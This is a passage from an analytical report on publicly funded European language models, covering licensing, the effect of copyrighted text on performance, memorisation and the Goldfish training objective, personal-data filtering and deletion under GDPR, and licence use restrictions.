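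The second Comma run repeated some sources up to 16 times. The model still performed competitively, but its developers warn that this much repetition probably brings diminishing returns, and they don't regard the result as the best achievable with their data. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise passages. The figure of 7.5 repetitions is an average over a collection that includes 283 billion tokens of program code and many administrative documents. A developer who wanted mostly modern prose would have to repeat the modern prose in the collection far more often.

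Langlais and colleagues accept this limit and say Common Corpus on its own suits only small models. They also believe such collections are still missing a lot of open material, because much of it is hard to find online.

### GPT-NL against Apertus

GPT-NL applies a permission-only rule to a model with 26 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of Comma, but its training data also includes privately licensed text. A March 2026 presentation by GPT-NL describes three passes over a dataset of about 540 billion tokens, or 1.6 trillion tokens in total.

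GPT-NL's first benchmark results are poor. TNO published them in a technical document in late 2025, and Edwin Rijgersberg analysed them in June 2026. Rijgersberg created GEITje and led the Netherlands Forensic Institute's part of the GPT-NL project until September 2025. On each of four Dutch tests, GPT-NL scored below at least two of the three comparison models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2), none of which was built specifically for Dutch. On factual knowledge, it scored barely above chance.

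Keller added the smaller Apertus to the comparison because its developers use the open web but respect opt-outs. Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four tests. Open Future stresses that this was not a controlled experiment, but concludes that the decision to exclude lawful web text from GPT-NL's training is limiting its performance.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond what the scores show. Keller stresses that Apertus won with only 8 billion parameters. But its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times GPT-NL's 2.5 × 10²³. Some of its lead must come from the extra training. The GPT-NL scores also predate the model's instruction tuning, although Rijgersberg does not expect the tuning to change them dramatically.

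GPT-NL scored poorly on factual knowledge, but its developers can fairly reply that they never wanted a model that memorises facts. They designed it to work with documents that the user supplies, and IO+, a Dutch technology news site, lists summarising and simplifying texts among the model's main purposes. That doesn't explain why Apertus also did better on summarisation and reading comprehension.

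### What Norwegian books and newspapers add

In late 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers used their works to train language models. The culture ministry told the National Library to find out how much those works contribute to such models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiment, which used 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and about 270,000 GPU-hours.

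The researchers had unusually good material because publishers in Norway must deposit their works with the National Library, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the newspapers. They built a base dataset of 40 billion words and an extended one of 82 billion, which added the publishers' books and newspapers. They trained one model from scratch on each dataset, for the same number of steps. They also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on particular kinds of text, then tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks.

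| Text added | How | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All publishers' books and newspapers | Trained from scratch | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | Extra training | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | Extra training | +6.4% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | Extra training | +5.5% |
| Nonfiction | Extra training | +3.2% |
| Fiction | Extra training | −1.4% |

Newspapers seem to account for most of the benefit. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's writing more varied. The researchers say they need better tests of creative writing.

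The experiment measures what publishers' works add to a dataset that already contained ordinary web text, so it doesn't show how much a licence-only rule would reduce performance. The figures may also be somewhat too high. The extended dataset grew by 42 billion words, but only 26 billion of them came from the publishers. Much of the rest was text in other languages, which the team added to keep the proportions constant. In the other comparisons, the adapted models had about 16% more training than the base model. But extra training alone can't explain the whole pattern, since the fiction model had just as much and got worse.

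The team repeated the main comparison with models that started from the weights of Mistral 7B, and the difference almost vanished. Either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data included similar works. Starting from an existing model is the easiest way to make up for missing text, but it brings in whatever text the developer used, which is a problem for anyone who wants clean training data.

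After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering the base dataset. The team could no longer publish its base models, so it removed about 1 billion words of newspaper text from the dataset and trained new ones, which performed equally well.

### Should developers pay for text?

The Norwegian results support the publishers' case for payment. If newspapers make a model measurably better, a state that uses their work for free is asking a struggling industry to subsidise its AI policy. Payment can also secure archives that crawlers cannot reach. But a scheme that paid by measured benefit would pay newspapers and give novelists nothing, which the authors' organisations presumably did not intend.

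GPT-NL's agreement shows how small the payments could be. Publishers receive nothing in advance, but they and the other contributors share half of the model's net licence revenue. If licences earned €1 million a year after costs and 30 news titles divided half of it equally, each would get less than €17,000. Keller objects that a weak model will earn very little, so the publishers' share will be worth almost nothing. Freelancers and small websites have no practical way to negotiate a deal, and it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will receive anything.

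He proposes a levy on the revenue of all commercial services that use models trained on public information. Developers could then use the text freely, and the money would also support libraries and open projects such as Wikipedia. Unlike a voluntary contract, the levy would reach the large companies that earn the most. The strongest objection is that many publishers want control as well as money. In TNO's *GPT-NL Progress Report #2* (2026), the product manager Saskia Lensink recalls that publishers worried mainly about what would happen to their data once it was in a model. A levy would take away their right to refuse. It would also need new legislation, so a public project cannot adopt it on its own.

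### The effect on small languages

Small languages are short of text even when developers use the web. After filtering, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion distinct English tokens for TildeOpen, but 9.8 billion in Latvian, 0.5 billion in Maltese and 0.3 billion in Irish. They already repeated the text in these three languages more than twice. Allowing only openly licensed and public-domain text would remove most of it. English-language developers could still use a large stock of US government documents and old books, but at most nine of the EU's 24 official languages have at least 10 billion tokens in Common Corpus.

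The strongest reply is that governments own a lot of text and could release it. Dutch council documents alone contain more tokens than all the Latvian text in TildeOpen, and van Oort and colleagues report that no other training corpus included the Dutch-only collections they assembled, which total 36 billion tokens. But Latvia has about a tenth of the Netherlands' population and cannot expect its councils to produce as much. Council minutes also lack the jokes, recipes and arguments from which a model learns ordinary language. For Latvian or Maltese, public funders would probably achieve more by opening state and library collections and adding them to web text whose rightsholders have not opted out than by trying to replace the web text.

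## Can training stop a model from reproducing the texts it learned from?

The Apertus team changed the training procedure to keep the model from memorizing passages word for word. In the team's tests, the model almost never reproduced passages that appeared up to 128 times in the training data. The exceptions were famous works with many slightly different copies on the web. Popular songs and books may be exposed to the same problem, because people copy those widely too.

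### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce its training text word for word. It became a larger legal risk on 11 November 2025, when the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this alone was a reproduction under copyright law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that, in the court's view, section 44b of the German Copyright Act, Germany's version of the Article 4 mining exception, covered neither the memorisation nor the output. On this reasoning, a developer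 could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright if the model memorised the text.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the lyrics and pay damages, and it could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court expected the EU Court of Justice to clarify the law in Like Company v Google, but Advocate General Szpunar has since advised the EU Court not to answer the questions about training in that case.

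The Munich court ruled the same way again in July 2026, finding against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly, and that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The court also treated offering the model as communicating the songs to the public. Suno runs its model as a service, but it is hard to see why publishing the weights would be legally safer.

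Open-weight developers have fewer ways to comply with copyright law than OpenAI. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests filters that block infringing output, along with licensing or retraining for later versions. OpenAI can run a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. Safeguards added to the weights after pretraining are also fragile. EPFL's technical report on Apertus cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned aligned models on a small dataset and recovered thousands of training examples. The Apertus team therefore tried to prevent memorisation during pretraining, although neither the AI Act nor any known funding term required the technique they used.

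### How the Goldfish objective works

In ordinary pretraining, every token counts towards the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions were. For a passage of L tokens,

standard loss = −(1/L) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigned to the actual token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. The loss falls to zero if the model predicts the whole passage with certainty, so training on the same passage many times encourages the model to memorize it.

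Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the sum:

Goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still uses the skipped tokens as input when it predicts later ones, but it is never trained to predict the skipped tokens themselves. When it later generates the passage, it has to predict each of them without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

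The gaps must be in the same places each time the passage appears. If they moved, the model would eventually learn every token. Apertus's developers therefore let the preceding 50 tokens decide:

1. Multiply the identification numbers of the 50 tokens together.
2. Divide the product by the size of a fixed table of random numbers between 0 and 1, and keep the remainder.
3. Look up the table entry at that position.
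4. Skip the token if the entry is below 0.02, which happens about once in 50 tokens.

This kind of calculation is called a hash. A simplified example uses three preceding tokens instead of 50, a table of 100 entries and the invented sentence "the keeper lit the lamp at dusk". If "the" is token 4, "keeper" is 11 and "lit" is 7, the three tokens before "lamp" give 11 × 7 × 4 = 308, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 100. If entry 8 in the table is 0.013, training skips "lamp" wherever it follows "keeper lit the". A model reciting the sentence might then write "candle" instead.

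Skipping one token in 50 costs little. Of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens,

15 trillion ÷ 50 = 0.3 trillion

did not count towards the loss, which matches EPFL's own figure. The other 14.7 trillion did. In comparisons between small models trained with and without Goldfish, the team found similar benchmark scores, and the largest Goldfish model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than its standard twin on most tests.

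The setting is also much lighter than the original, skipping one token in 50 where Hans and colleagues mostly skipped one in three or four. In their example, a model predicts each memorised token with 99.9% probability and each skipped token with 95%. It would recite 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time after standard training, but only 1% of the time if training skipped every third token. With one gap in 50, the same formula gives about 60%. That figure drops to about 2% if the model guesses only half of the skipped tokens correctly, so the lighter setting depends heavily on the gaps being hard to guess.

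Short passages may contain no skipped tokens. If each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, a run of 50 tokens has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none. A chorus or a short poem could fit within 50 tokens.

### Testing Apertus with old books

To measure memorisation, the Apertus team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in the pretraining data. The number of times a passage appeared varied by group, from 1 to 128. After training, the team gave the model the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens (roughly 370 words) it produced with the true continuation.

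The main measure was Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the model's output and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. For example, the true text might be "the keeper lit the lamp at dusk" and the model's output "the keeper lit a lamp before dusk". If words are counted instead of tokens, five of the seven match in order, so the score is 0.71. A perfect copy scores 1. Unrelated passages from Gutenberg score about 0.18, because common words such as "the" and "and" appear in a similar order in any two English texts.

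The results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with prompts of 500 tokens, hardly changed with repetition:

| Times in training | Rouge-L, most likely token each time | Rouge-L, some randomness | Longest exact match, most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 5 tokens |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 5 to 6 tokens |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 5 tokens |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 6 to 7 tokens |

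When the model always chose the most likely next token, it often repeated itself in loops, which could have lowered the overlap score even if training had done nothing to prevent copying. Sampling with some randomness is a useful check on this, because the model then used nearly as varied a vocabulary as the original books, and the overlap stayed just as low.

No version of Apertus was trained without Goldfish, so the test alone cannot show how much the technique contributed. The best evidence comes from smaller models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the standard loss on 83 billion tokens, including Gutenberg passages repeated up to 128 times. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages in the most repeated group. The Apertus team, which includes the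 same researchers, trained comparable models with Goldfish. Those models' recall stayed low, though it rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated passages.

These passages made up a much larger share of the small models' training than of Apertus's, and Apertus later trained on trillions of other tokens. Some of its low recall could therefore be ordinary forgetting. However, among the best-remembered passages, those planted earlier in training were remembered better than those planted later, which is some evidence against this explanation. EPFL cautions that the two sets of texts may differ in difficulty.

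A determined user could also try harder to extract text than the team did. Hans and colleagues attacked their own models with beam search, which tracks many possible continuations at once and can therefore try several words for each gap. Skipping one token in three still protected against this attack, but beam search recovered more text when the gaps were further apart. Apertus has far fewer gaps, and its published weights let anyone run such an attack. More generally, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that a failed extraction does not prove that a model has memorised nothing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that tests for exact matches miss close copies. Rouge-L is less likely to miss them because it tolerates small changes.

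### Why Keats and the Bible got through

The Apertus team found 22 strongly recalled sequences, with a Rouge-L of at least 0.7, among 10,672 probes, or about 0.2%. This count excludes tables, recipe lists and similar text that a model can reproduce by learning a template. All 22 came from canonical works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The planted Gutenberg passages included these works, but they also appeared many times elsewhere in the 15 trillion training tokens.

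The web copies often had different line breaks or spacing, which is enough to stop the hash from skipping the same words in every copy. In the invented sentence about the keeper, suppose another website starts a new line after "lit" and the line break is token 3. The three tokens before "lamp" are now "lit", the line break and "the", which give 7 × 3 × 4 = 84. If entry 84 in the table is 0.61, training doesn't skip "lamp", so the model learns the word from this copy even though training skipped it in the other.

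With a window of 50 tokens, changing one token can move the gaps in the next 50. The Gutenberg passages have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so a typical window contains two or more. A copy with different line breaks will therefore share very few windows with the Gutenberg version, and most of its gaps will be elsewhere.

Popular songs pose much the same problem. Lyrics sites, fan pages and forums print the same verses in different layouts, and removing the websites that opted out leaves the copies from other sites in the data. The low average in the Apertus test mostly reflects books that few people copy. Famous works, for which the protection failed, are a better guide to the lyrics in the GEMA case. However, few modern works can have as many copies online as the Bible, and it is unclear how many copies a model needs before it can recite a text. The 22 sequences raise no copyright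 problem themselves. The team could test lyrics directly by prompting Apertus with the opening lines of the nine songs.

Part of this problem looks fixable. Hans and colleagues recommend standardising spaces and similar details before computing the hash, a step missing from Apertus's published algorithm. They also used a window of only 13 tokens, so that one difference in the text would affect fewer of the skipped tokens. If the window is too short, however, the model may never learn the last word of a common phrase. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a 13-token window reduced exact recall to about the level of unseen text in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, apart from a small rise in the larger one. But those runs skipped half of all tokens, which would be expensive over a whole pretraining run.

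### TildeOpen's cap on repetition

Tilde used standard token prediction and limited repetition instead, showing TildeOpen each document at most 2.5 times on average. The cap mattered mainly for small languages. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the figure by citing 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues as evidence that memorisation risk rises at three to four repetitions. Those experiments mainly measured how much a model still gains from repeated text, so they are a weak basis for a memorisation limit. Xu and colleagues offer better support, since their models reproduced no passage of more than 50 tokens after fewer than eight exposures.

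A cap on documents only works if the developer recognises copies of the same document. Tilde removed duplicates across the whole dataset for most languages. The English data was too large for this, so the company relied on the original compilers to have removed them. It checked French and German only within each source. A song on 40 English websites could therefore count as 40 documents.

To test the result, Tilde took 965 documents from the last part of the training data, gave the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the second half. The main measure was ChrF++, which counts matching words and short strings of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Average overlap was low. The team examined the 51 documents that scored above 45:

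| Flagged text | Documents | Tilde's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel translations | 23 | Both halves contain the same content in different languages |
| Program code | 13 | Predictable structure |
| Mathematics | 6 | Formulaic text |
| Ordinary text in eight languages | 9 | Mostly similar topics or website boilerplate, and one repeated medical text |

The Estonian medical text appeared three times in the Estonian portion of the training data and twice among the translations, besides versions in other languages. That is already twice the cap. Its score of 47 indicates partial overlap, not a word-for-word copy, but the case shows how duplicates get past a limit on documents.

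Bergmanis and colleagues conclude that the risk of verbatim reproduction is low. That is reasonable for a typical document, especially as the model had seen the tested documents recently. But the test is less informative than the Swiss one because Tilde did not compare the scores with those for unseen text or vary the number of repetitions. A sample of 965 documents from such a large dataset is also unlikely to include many famous songs or novels.

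### Tests by outsiders

No independent team appears to have published an extraction test of Apertus or TildeOpen. The nearest equivalent is *RECAP* (2025), which tested OLMo-2-32B, a fully open model that the Allen Institute trained without Goldfish.

*RECAP* extracted a good deal of text from public-domain books known to be in OLMo's training data. Several copyrighted bestsellers gave similar results, while books published after the model's training yielded nothing. The paper suggests that the bestsellers may have entered the data through copies on the web, which also defeated the hash in Apertus. Running the same test on Apertus with these bestsellers would show whether Goldfish protects the books that people copy most.

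## How is personal data removed, and what exposure under data protection law remains?

Publicly funded projects mostly remove personal data that has a fixed format, such as e-mail addresses and bank account numbers, but leave names, employers and illnesses in the training text. Data protection law covers these too, so developers need a legal justification for using them, and publishing the dataset makes that justification harder to establish. The projects handle deletion least well. By late July 2026 the Apertus team had not supplied the filter it had promised for deletion requests, and nobody can recall model weights that other people have copied.

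### What the filters catch

The Apertus team searches its text with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A pattern for e-mail addresses, for instance, matches an @ sign with permitted characters on both sides. According to the model's technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the software replaces e-mail addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers) with neutral markers. The team describes this as a best-effort method for hundreds of terabytes of data.

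Tilde's filter for TildeOpen is similar but includes phone numbers, and it inserts invented values instead of markers. An invented paragraph from a school newsletter shows what each filter would change:

> Anna Keller, 43, teaches chemistry at Seefeld School in Zug. She has had multiple sclerosis since 2019. Parents can reach her at anna.keller@example.ch or on 041 000 00 00. Donations towards her treatment can go to CH9300762011623852957.

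| Detail | Apertus | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | Becomes a marker | Becomes an invented address |
| Bank account number | Becomes a marker | Becomes an invented number |
| Phone number | Stays | Becomes an invented number |
| Name and age | Stay | Stay |
| Employer and town | Stay | Stay |
| Illness | Stays | Stays |

Both filters leave her diagnosis, the most sensitive detail, attached to her name. Deleting her name would still leave her identifiable, because a small school probably has only one 43-year-old chemistry teacher.

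Removing names from trillions of tokens would be slow and error-prone, and a model trained without any names could not learn about public figures such as Marie Curie. In their legal analysis *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht*, Rosenthal and Veraldi (2025), two of the project's advisers, argue that developers need accurate personal data only about public figures. For everyone else, a model can learn the same grammar from an invented birthday. This supports Tilde's method, because a model can still learn how phone numbers are written from invented ones.

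The two lawyers don't expect developers to find all personal data, since checking each text individually would make training impossible. But they list phone numbers, credit card numbers, social security numbers, addresses and names as examples of data that can usefully be redacted automatically. The Apertus filter covers none of these unless "addresses" includes e-mail addresses.

The team did not filter personal details from its code and mathematics data because the patterns produced too many false matches there. A software version such as 10.4.0.2 has the same form as an IP address, and replacing it could break the example. However, much of the mathematics data comes from web pages in Common Crawl, which can include forum users' signatures and contact details. The team applied website opt-outs to this data but did not remove the personal details.

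Apertus 1.5 adds images and audio but uses the same filter, which matches text patterns and so cannot detect faces or voices. In its training-content summary, the Swiss National AI Institute mentions removing personal data from one of the six large image collections and none of the six audio collections. Some of the speech poses little privacy risk, such as recordings of the European Parliament, but one audio collection comes partly from podcasts and YouTube.

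### Which legal basis can a developer use?

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. An organisation that decides why and how to process such data is a controller and needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so companies usually rely on legitimate interest. They must show that they need the data for a legitimate purpose and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, confirmed in 2024 that AI developers can use this basis, as Varytimidou reports in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

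Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks. A public university would normally use Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest but requires a basis in EU or national law. A consortium of public and private partners may therefore need several legal bases for one dataset. In OpenEuroLLM, Charles University could rely on its statutory research task, while a company in the consortium would have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data.

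Swiss law makes a similar distinction but is easier on companies:

| Developer | EU | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Always needs a legal basis, usually legitimate interest | Needs a justification only in certain cases, such as breaching a data protection principle or ignoring a person's objection |
| Public university | Usually needs a public-interest task set out in law | Needs a statutory basis; cannot rely on an overriding interest |

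For ETH Zurich, Rosenthal and Veraldi find that basis in Article 36c of the ETH Act, which allows the federal institutes to process personal data, including sensitive data, when a research project requires it. They consider training a language model to be research because it extracts knowledge about language and helps answer open questions about machine learning. In their view, releasing the model does not change this, any more than publishing a scientific paper does. The argument fits the first Apertus well, but it will be harder to make if the model becomes a regularly updated service for companies, because the statute covers only what a research project needs.

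Swiss data protection law has no general exemption for AI. The federal data protection commissioner confirmed in May 2025 that the data protection act applies directly to AI, according to Mondaq's *FDPIC confirms direct applicability of data protection law to AI*. The article, by two lawyers, also recommends an impact assessment before training and a public privacy notice, since developers cannot contact everyone whose data they use.

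In VISCHER's *AI training* (2025), an English summary of their analysis, Rosenthal and Veraldi write that the GDPR is irrelevant to training by Swiss institutions in Switzerland. Their conclusion does not cover a German company that downloads Apertus and uses it on its customers' data, or Prelude, which an EU consortium trained in Italy.

### Research and sensitive data

The GDPR lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, and they need not notify each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort. They can also refuse a deletion request if deletion would seriously impair the research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the research allows it.

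There is a reasonable case that the GDPR's research provisions cover a publicly funded model, because the recitals interpret research broadly and include technological development. The case is weaker if the funder wanted small companies to build products on the model, as it is under the research exception in copyright law. A university that cannot use the research provisions must justify its handling of each kind of personal data under the ordinary rules.

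Those rules are strictest for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Processing it requires an exception to the prohibition in Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. VISCHER suggests that two exceptions could apply to AI training, one for information the person published and one for research, but admits that it did not fully examine the question.

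If Anna Keller wrote about her illness on a public blog, the developer can argue that she made it public herself, but that exception fails if the school printed it without asking her. A developer processing billions of pages cannot tell the two cases apart, and a filter for e-mail addresses does not detect mentions of illness. The research exception is more practical, but it depends on EU or national law that authorises the processing, so a consortium with partners in several countries may not have the same protection everywhere.

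In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the AI Act amendment adopted in July 2026. The draft recognised AI development as a possible legitimate interest and added an exception for sensitive data that remains in training material despite efforts to avoid it. Developers would have to remove any they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. A company that runs a closed model could try to do this, but a fully open project could not, because it gives both the text and the weights to everyone.

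### Are the weights personal data?

A language model's weights contain no list of people, and a fact about someone appears only when a user enters a suitable prompt. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model therefore stores no personal data. Rosenthal and Veraldi reject this view, although it would have helped their client, because models can learn facts about famous people, such as Donald Trump's birthday.

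The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) also rejects a general rule. Under the opinion, regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant. Regulators must consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, and they expect the developer to provide evidence.

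Open weights make this test harder to pass. OpenAI can limit how many questions a user asks and block suspicious ones, but anyone who downloads Apertus can query it millions of times in private. They can also study the checkpoints and search the training data for names to ask about.

The Goldfish technique gives personal data only limited protection, because a damaging fact can be very short. A ten-token sentence has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no skipped token. A model can also learn a fact from several pages that word it differently. The best protection for most people is that the web rarely mentions them, since models seldom memorize what appears only once or twice in their training data.

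Rosenthal and Veraldi make the same point and conclude that models mainly memorise facts about public figures, in whom there is usually a legitimate public interest. They acknowledge that the case is harder for people who are no longer in the news. A hypothetical example is a shopkeeper who was acquitted in a widely reported trial in 2009, but whose name the model may have learned to connect with the charge. The lawyers suggest that the model arguably doesn't contain such a person's data in the legal sense, because hardly anyone will still ask about them.

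This is their least convincing argument. The people most likely to enter the shopkeeper's name are prospective employers and landlords, whose questions could harm him the most. The developer of an open-weight model also doesn't see the prompts, so it can't know how often people ask.

However, treating all weights as personal data would have the odd result of making everyone who stored a copy a controller, even if they didn't know they had it, perhaps because it was inside another program. Mondaq's *Language models with and without personal data* argues that data protection duties apply to people and their activities, not to things. The trainer, the company that runs a chatbot and someone with a forgotten copy on a laptop could then have different duties for the same file. This approach is sensible, but the trainer still has to work out what to do when someone objects.

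### What happens to a deletion request?

The first Apertus release came with a plan. According to the usage policy that EPFL and its partners attached to the model, the Swiss National AI Institute would regularly publish a file of hash values based on the deletion requests it received. Users could apply the file as an output filter, and the institute strongly advised them to download it every six months. The likeliest design would work as follows:

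1. Anna Keller asks the institute to delete her data.
2. The institute converts her name into a hash, a string of characters that does not directly reveal the name, and adds it to the file.
3. A company that runs Apertus downloads the file.
4. The company's software hashes the names in each answer and removes any that match the file.

Hashing avoids publishing a plain list of people who want to be forgotten, but it has several weaknesses. "Anna Keller" and "A. Keller" produce unrelated hashes, so the filter would miss the second. It would also miss a sentence about "the chemistry teacher at Seefeld School", and it would remove the name of everyone else called Anna Keller. Anyone could hash the names in a phone book, look for matches and find out who had asked for deletion. And someone looking for private information would leave the filter off.

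The institute doesn't appear to have put the plan into practice. The model card for the first version, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated on 27 July 2026, almost eleven months after the release, that "no output filter is provided". According to the card for the new version, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team instead aims to handle deletion requests by updating the filters in its data pipeline and to release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to switch to the new weights every six months.

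Retraining is better in principle, because it can keep the data out of the model instead of hiding it afterwards. But the team did not train Apertus 1.5 from scratch. It continued training the first version, adding 2 trillion tokens to the 15 trillion that the larger model had already processed:

2 ÷ 17 ≈ 12%

Updated filters could therefore affect only the last 12% of the larger model's training, or about 21% for the smaller model, which received 4 trillion additional tokens. If the first version had learned something about Anna Keller, the new version started with it. Further training might weaken it, but isn't guaranteed to.

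A model trained from scratch would solve this part of the problem, and the Apertus team told ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that it planned a completely new foundation model towards the end of 2026. If the team applies all the deletion requests to that model's data, the new model will be a much better response to them than version 1.5. A half-yearly cycle would still be slow for an EU project, because the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay and normally gives controllers one month to tell the person who asked what they have done.

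Older copies remain in any case. The first 70-billion-parameter base model was still available on its Swiss AI page after the release of version 1.5, and the page recorded 528 downloads in the month before 27 July 2026. Under the usage policy, each user is an independent controller of any personal data the model processes, so Anna Keller would have to contact every company that runs Apertus, without knowing which ones do.

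Rosenthal and Veraldi think it is reasonable to ask people to request output filtering, as they already do with search engines, instead of objecting to training. The comparison works for ChatGPT because OpenAI can block a name for all users, but no operator can do that for an open-weight model.

The developers could at least notify the people who downloaded the weights. Swiss AI requires anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 to share an e-mail address and username, but this contact list will never be complete because the Apache licence lets people pass copies on. GPT-NL's builders can reach recipients more easily because they decide who receives the weights. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires controllers to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An EU project with even a partial contact list would find it harder to rely on those exceptions.

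### Should a project publish text that names people?

People cannot object to the use of their data if they don't know about it. A closed developer can withhold its training text, but anyone can search the training text of a fully open project. A researcher who finds Anna Keller's diagnosis in a public dataset can report it, and other developers can then remove it from their copies. But publishing the dataset also gives everyone else the diagnosis in a form that is easy to search and copy. If the school later deletes its newsletter, the dataset may be the only place where the diagnosis remains public.

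The legal analysis behind Apertus concludes that training is lawful, but that conclusion does not justify publishing the training data. Rosenthal and Veraldi assume that the source texts will not be made public, and they want restricted access to any training data that the developer keeps. Yet the Swiss National AI Institute generally plans to publish the datasets it has repackaged for version 1.5. Much of this text is already available elsewhere, which reduces the additional harm, but someone would still have to justify each new publication.

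EU funding creates a similar conflict, because the FINETUNE call asked for the release of "anonymised" training datasets. Under the GDPR, text is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. Replacing e-mail addresses and bank details falls far short of that standard, and removing every identifying detail from a web dataset would destroy much of its value. A consortium can meet the condition only if the Commission accepts a much looser meaning of "anonymised", and that meaning would not bind a data protection authority.

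Publishing scripts that rebuild the dataset from its original sources is a better compromise than publishing another copy. The Apertus team did this for its first version. If the owner of an original dataset deletes Anna Keller's paragraph, later rebuilds will omit it. Researchers would no longer get exactly the text the model was trained on, which weakens one of the main benefits of full openness. With published copies, deletion can draw attention to the person, because anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and see what was removed.

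## Should a state-funded model carry use restrictions in its licence?

Developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them, but they can attach terms to the download. BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022, had a licence that prohibited a list of harmful uses. Apertus and Prelude were released under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions. Public projects seem to have lost little by dropping such restrictions. No court is known to have enforced a list like BLOOM's, and one that broad would hinder hospitals and public authorities, which are obvious users of a state-funded model.

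### How a responsible-use licence works

A licence is a rights holder's permission to do something that would otherwise infringe their rights. Apache 2.0 gives that permission on light conditions, such as keeping copyright notices and marking changes. A responsible-use licence, often called a responsible AI licence (RAIL), gives permission only to people who avoid certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed such licences as a legally enforceable complement to legislation, with each developer deciding which uses to exclude.

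BLOOM is the best-known publicly supported model with use restrictions in its licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the licence lets people build on the model but prohibits, among other things, breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit fraud or another crime. The full list also covers medical advice and text meant for use in law enforcement, the courts or asylum decisions.

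An invented case shows how the terms are supposed to travel:

1. A software company downloads BLOOM and fine-tunes it to summarise official files.
2. It sells the result to an immigration authority. BLOOM's licence obliges the company to put the same restrictions into that contract.
3. The authority uses the product to predict which applicants will commit fraud, which is on the list.
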